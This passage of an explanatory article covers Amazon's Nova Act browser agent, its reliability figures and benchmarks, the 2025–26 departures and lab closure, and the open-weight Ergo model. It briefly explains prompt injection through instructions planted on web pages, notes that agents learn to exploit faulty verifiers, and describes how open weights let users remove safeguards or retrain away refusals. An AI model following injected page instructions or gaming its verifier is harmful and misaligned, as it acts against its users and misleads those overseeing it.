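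Failures are harder to use in training because an agent may do 50 things right and then make one mistake. If training discourages everything it did, the agent can lose good behaviors. The lab's remedies included giving partial credit for reaching milestones and limiting how much a single long failure could influence the model.

The comparison with Go has a weakness. The rules of Go determine who won, so a simulator can score any game perfectly, but office work requires someone to build a reliable verifier for each kind of task. The lab warned that a model will learn to exploit a faulty verifier. It is easy to check that an email exists but harder to check that it is good, and Luan told Heath that the industry had to move next to agents "without verifiable rewards." The method the lab published mostly applies to work with a clear, checkable result.

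### How reliable was it?

Small error rates compound over a long task. If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent can't recover from mistakes, a 98 percent success rate per step gives about a 67 percent chance of completing the task (0.98 to the power of 20). At 99.5 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent. Luan mentioned customers with a software test of 93 steps. At 99.5 percent per step, the agent would complete that test only 63 percent of the time, and reaching 90 percent would take about 99.9 percent per step. These figures are pessimistic because real agents can often recover from mistakes, but they show why Luan's team spent so much effort on drop-down menus.

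When Amazon launched Nova Act in March 2025, it reported scores above 90 percent on internal tests of tricky interactions such as date pickers and pop-ups. It also published results on two public benchmarks that test whether a model can find and use the right element on a screen.

| Benchmark (March 2025) | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
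| ScreenSpot Web Icon | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Amazon called this performance "best-in-class", although Nova Act came last on GroundUI Web. Amazon's staff ran the rivals' models themselves, with simple prompts, and reported that the other prompts they tried didn't help. The larger problem is that these benchmarks measure single interactions. If each interaction succeeds 90 percent of the time, a task with five of them will succeed only 59 percent of the time.

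AWS released Nova Act for general use on December 2, 2025, with a new model based on Nova 2 Lite. In Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work*, the lab reported that Nova Act did better than other models on WorkArena L1, a set of basic tasks in business software, and on both versions of REAL Bench, which uses replicas of popular websites. These benchmarks test whole tasks, so they are better evidence than tests of individual steps. But REAL Bench's replicas resemble the gyms the agent trained in, so a high score doesn't show that it can handle live websites equally well.

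Amazon's reliability figures are difficult to compare. In August 2025 Luan told Heath that several businesses had success rates of 95 percent or more, against an average of 60 percent for other agents, and that the target was 99 percent. In December, AWS advertised "over 90% task reliability" in *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act*. Neither Luan nor AWS, in its December announcements, said how many workflows the figures covered, how difficult they were, or whether a run counted as a success if the agent stopped to ask a person for help. AWS gives no task success rate in the service card and advises customers to measure their own.

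The type of an agent's failures matters as much as their rate. Luan told VentureBeat that if an agent updating a customer record "deletes your database one out of ten times", nobody would use it again. A 90 percent reliable agent also fails one time in ten, and it is useful only if most of those failures are harmless.

The best-known customers mostly used Nova Act for tasks where errors did fairly little harm. The car rental company Hertz used it to test whether people could make, change and cancel reservations on its website, and said that work that had taken weeks now took hours. A failed test would only delay that work. The password manager 1Password used it to log in to hundreds of different websites with a single prompt. Sola, an automation startup, had more at stake because it ran business-critical processes hundreds of thousands of times a month. All three accounts come from Amazon's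 launch announcement, which gives no error rates for them.

Amazon's satellite internet business, Leo, reduced its use of the model by having Nova Act work through each website test once. The system then replayed the recorded steps without AI, three times faster, and used the agent again only when the page changed.

These 2025 results can't establish where Nova Act ranks in December 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of much stronger models and agents have improved a great deal. Agents still had trouble with live software this year. In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), a researcher at the lab, gave the example of an agent that can submit an expense claim in a simulation but mishandles an expired login session. Nova Act remained on sale through AWS after the San Francisco site closed, according to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*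 (2026).

### Safeguards and limits

The service card covers the version released in December 2025. Nova Act accepts commands of up to about 10,000 characters and takes at most 100 steps per task, in browser sessions of up to 30 minutes. It works best in English. AWS bars customers from using it for surveillance, manipulation, unlawful decision-making or access to restricted content.

Nova Act blocked 96.4 percent of a set of prompts asking for help with things like fraud or weapons. AWS did not publish the prompts or say how many there were. The system is also designed to refuse to open suspected phishing sites.

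Prompt injection is a harder problem for a browser agent. The agent has to read web pages to do its job, and it may follow instructions that an attacker has put on a page as if they came from its user. AWS trained the model to resist such attacks but says it "cannot guarantee" that it will resist them all. AWS recommends limiting the damage in advance. The toolkit blocks file uploads and access to local files by default, and developers can give it a list of permitted websites. AWS also suggests writing the restriction into the command in plain English, but this is surely weaker, because it depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

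Nova Act can hand a task to a person when it gets stuck or reaches a point where the developer has required approval. AWS recommends human checks for sensitive operations such as financial transactions, and leaves customers to build them in. At the March launch, Amazon told developers that once an agent was working, there was "no need to watch it perform each action". That is reasonable for ordering a salad but risky for a payment, because an agent that mistakes a failure for a success won't flag the error.

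## The departures, the San Francisco closure and Amazon's later models

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Prasad and Luan left the AGI organization, and Amazon closed the San Francisco lab's office and stopped developing most of the Nova models. A research team under Pieter Abbeel remained and released a new model called Ergo on December 1, 2026.

### Prasad's exit and the new organization

On December 17, 2025, two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Andy Jassy told staff in a memo, which Amazon published, that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Jassy combined the AGI organization with the teams for custom chips and quantum computing and put Peter DeSantis in charge. DeSantis had spent 27 years at Amazon, mostly in cloud infrastructure, and had led the launch of EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing power. Abbeel, who had founded the San Francisco lab with Luan, took over the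 team that built the base models and kept working with Amazon's robotics team.

Jassy wrote that Amazon often starts a new business wherever customers first need it and moves it somewhere more suitable once it has grown. He thought these technologies had reached that point, and he saw advantages in "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". That is a good reason to put models and chips under one person, since a company that designs both can make each suit the other, but it doesn't explain why quantum computing was included.

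He credited Prasad with "twelve state-of-the-art foundation models" that tens of thousands of companies were using. He also wrote that Prasad had decided to leave, but did not say why. Prasad had not hinted at leaving when GeekWire interviewed him at re:Invent that month. In that interview, he called Nova Forge "a game changer" and complained that Silicon Valley portrayed AGI as "some kind of a god power". Prasad later became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

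Reporters were less impressed with the models than Jassy was. GeekWire considered Nova competitive on benchmarks but wrote that people still generally saw Amazon as a "fast follower", behind OpenAI and Google. It also cited a report that Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion or more in OpenAI. Nova's reputation may have contributed to Prasad's departure, but Jassy didn't suggest it had.

### Luan and the other Adept founders

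Luan followed in February 2026. In a LinkedIn post quoted by GeekWire, he said he was leaving that week "to cook up something new" and had "a bet for what's next". He wrote that he could have taken on more at Amazon, but "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities".

Luan defines AGI modestly, as help with anything on a computer, so his phrase "AGI so close" is a less dramatic claim than it sounds. But it doesn't explain why he left Amazon, which had reportedly attracted him with money for larger models. His remark about 100 percent of his time suggests that his other duties as a vice president were part of the reason. The reorganization may also have mattered, since it gave the base models to Abbeel, his co-leader at the lab, but that is speculation.

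Luan was the fourth of the five Adept co-founders at Amazon to leave. Erich Elsen had left after four months, apparently before Amazon announced the lab, and by February was at the data company Databricks. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye had each stayed about a year and then joined Meta. Kelsey Szot, the fifth co-founder, remained on the AGI team, as did Bryan Silverthorn, another recruit from Adept, who continued to lead research on training agent models. DeSantis led the wider group.

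The team had built Nova Act by the time the founders left, so their short stays don't by themselves make the Adept deal a failure. The departures also weaken the FTC's concern that talent gets locked up, at least when other large companies are hiring.

### The cuts of July 2026

In July 2026 Amazon confirmed that it had cut jobs in the AGI organization but did not say how many. GeekWire described the cuts as the latest in a series of smaller ones since January, when Amazon eliminated 16,000 jobs across the company. Later that week, a spokesperson confirmed The Information's report that the San Francisco site was also closing.

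The team there had peaked at about 80 people, and more than a dozen recruits from Adept had already left, according to GeekWire. The spokesperson said that the affected employees could look for other roles at Amazon and frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. Nova Act stayed on sale.

Within days, Business Insider reported that Amazon was also winding down most of its flagship Nova models: Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some employees called the new status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". Existing customers would still get support, but the models were no longer a development priority. Amazon had introduced Omni less than eight months earlier.

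The money and people went to Frontier Model Research, a group led by Abbeel that was to present a new flagship model at re:Invent. Amazon told Reuters that it was still supporting the Nova models its customers relied on and was investing in "the next generation of frontier model research". The Reuters story, which Asharq Al-Awsat published as *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, listed Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic and Nova Forge as other parts of the family. Reuters also reported that Amazon had struggled to generate the kind of buzz for Nova that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had for their models.

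### Had Amazon given up?

The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* gave the harshest interpretation, saying that Amazon had "quit a race it never led" and had "stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself". It cited the loss of two leaders and a lab in quick succession, and the tens of billions of dollars Amazon had put into Anthropic. Amazon's spokesperson said that building large models was still "one of the most important things we're working on" and that the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers".

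It's hard to dispute that Amazon never led the AI race, but the claim that it had quit was doubtful even in July. The San Francisco team worked mainly on browser agents, while Abbeel's group was responsible for training large base models, so closing the San Francisco office was weak evidence about whether Amazon would keep training them. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* covered the same cutbacks and concluded that Amazon "isn't exiting the AI race".

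Amazon's statement was weak evidence too, since almost any company that cuts a research group can describe the cut as focus. Amazon also had less need than most companies to build a leading model itself. The Decoder reported that Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI could top $100 billion, and AWS earns money from hosting other companies' models. A better test was how competitive a model Abbeel's group would produce.

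### Ergo

In *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, Faisal (2026) described Ergo as the first model from Frontier Model Research, a team Amazon had assembled 11 months earlier under DeSantis. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 55 billion of them at a time. Its mixture-of-experts design divides the model into many smaller networks and activates a few of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run a very large model.

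Amazon built Ergo for writing software and for long tasks that an agent carries out alone. For example, a developer can give it a design document and get back a working feature. Anyone can download the weights, modify them and use them in commercial products without a license fee, subject to an acceptable use policy.

At the launch, DeSantis said Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models, "but it's close", and was "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago" (quoted in Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). Amazon (2026) published scores on twelve benchmarks, which readers can use to check these claims. The table shows six of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are Anthropic's current models, and GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.5 are OpenAI's.

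| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
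| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

DeSantis was right about the older models, since Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve benchmarks and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on eleven. But "close" is too generous a description of how it compared with the three current closed models. Ergo roughly matched them on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA but trailed all three by at least 12 points on eight of the twelve benchmarks. Although Amazon designed Ergo for long tasks, its gap to the best model was widest on Ultra Long Horizon, where Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high.

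Ergo ranked first or second among open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks, and first among the American ones. Its main rival was Kimi, which it beat on all three of Amazon's internal benchmarks but on only one of the nine public ones.

Amazon considers the internal tests "the most objective measure" because it draws them from real work across its businesses and keeps their data out of training. Prasad had asked for hidden test questions like these a year earlier. Kimi may have done better on the public tests partly because its developers had seen similar questions. But a team can also unintentionally tailor a model to the kinds of work its employer does, and nobody outside Amazon can inspect the hidden tasks to check whether this happened.

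The outside evidence favors Kimi over Ergo. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Ergo scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi, and that Amazon had left the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of its comparison.

### Speed and price

Amazon had a better case on speed and cost. On its AI SWE benchmark, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. The standard service on Bedrock produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips.

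A faster "Turbo" mode adds a second Amazon chip and reaches 2,200 tokens a second, though AWS offered it only as a limited preview and had not announced a price, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. The speed is useful because an agent may write a great deal of text and code before it finishes a job. Jassy had hoped for this sort of benefit when he put models and chips under DeSantis.

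Analysts who spoke to Fortune for *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) saw the release as a change of strategy. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy said Amazon had "figured that their play is on the cost side and on the efficiency side". Mike Gualtieri of Forrester said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Herrera also noted that Ergo gives AWS customers an alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

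So Amazon had not given up on large models, since it trained one with 1.1 trillion parameters. The Next Web's other claim, that Amazon had stopped trying to build the smartest model, is better supported. Amazon's first release after the reorganization was a generation behind the best closed models, by its own figures, and the company marketed it on price and speed. It had marketed the first Nova models the same way under Prasad, so the strategy changed less than the staff. Ergo was the group's first model, though, and the group may aim higher with later ones.

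The range of models narrowed. Ergo handles only text, while the Nova models Amazon was winding down could work with images or video. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, encouraged people to "fine-tune [Ergo], modify it, and build it into your commercial products". This pitch was awkward because Amazon also sells Nova Forge. Prasad's warning that open-weight models lose general skills when customers retrain them should apply to Ergo too.

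Ergo's size is another obstacle for customers who want to run it themselves, as LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) pointed out. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 550 gigabytes of memory.

### Ergo and the San Francisco lab

There is no well-documented link between Ergo and the San Francisco lab's research on agents. A connection is plausible because Abbeel helped lead the lab and then led the group that built Ergo. The lab's training method also suits programming, because software can test whether code works, much as the lab's verifiers checked web tasks. But other developers also train coding models by reinforcement learning, so even if Ergo was trained in a similar way, that wouldn't show that the method came from the lab.

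Ergo also can't replace Nova Act, because Nova Act works from screenshots and Ergo can't read images. The lab's two main interests were training agents by trial and error and getting them to use ordinary software through the screen. Only the first could have carried over to Ergo directly.

### Safety of an open-weight model

Amazon had published fairly detailed documentation for earlier models. It released a combined technical report and model card for the Nova 2 family, and its researchers evaluated Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite for severe risks. No equivalent for Ergo was prominent in the first days after its release. That is not unusual for Amazon, since Krishna and colleagues published their evaluation of Nova 2 Lite the month after the model's release.

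The timing matters more for Ergo because Amazon can't take back weights people have already downloaded. The stronger filters and monitoring it added for Nova 2 Lite run on Amazon's servers. Someone who runs Ergo on private hardware can leave out the filters, and Amazon can't see their requests. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The acceptable use policy forbids some uses but can't prevent them.

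Amazon's safety framework relies on safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold. A determined user can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so in practice the model has to stay below the thresholds without them. Two of the three thresholds concern automated hacking and automated AI research, and both depend heavily on programming, which Amazon trained Ergo to do. A useful evaluation would therefore test both the version of Ergo that Amazon released and versions that outsiders had retrained for these tasks.
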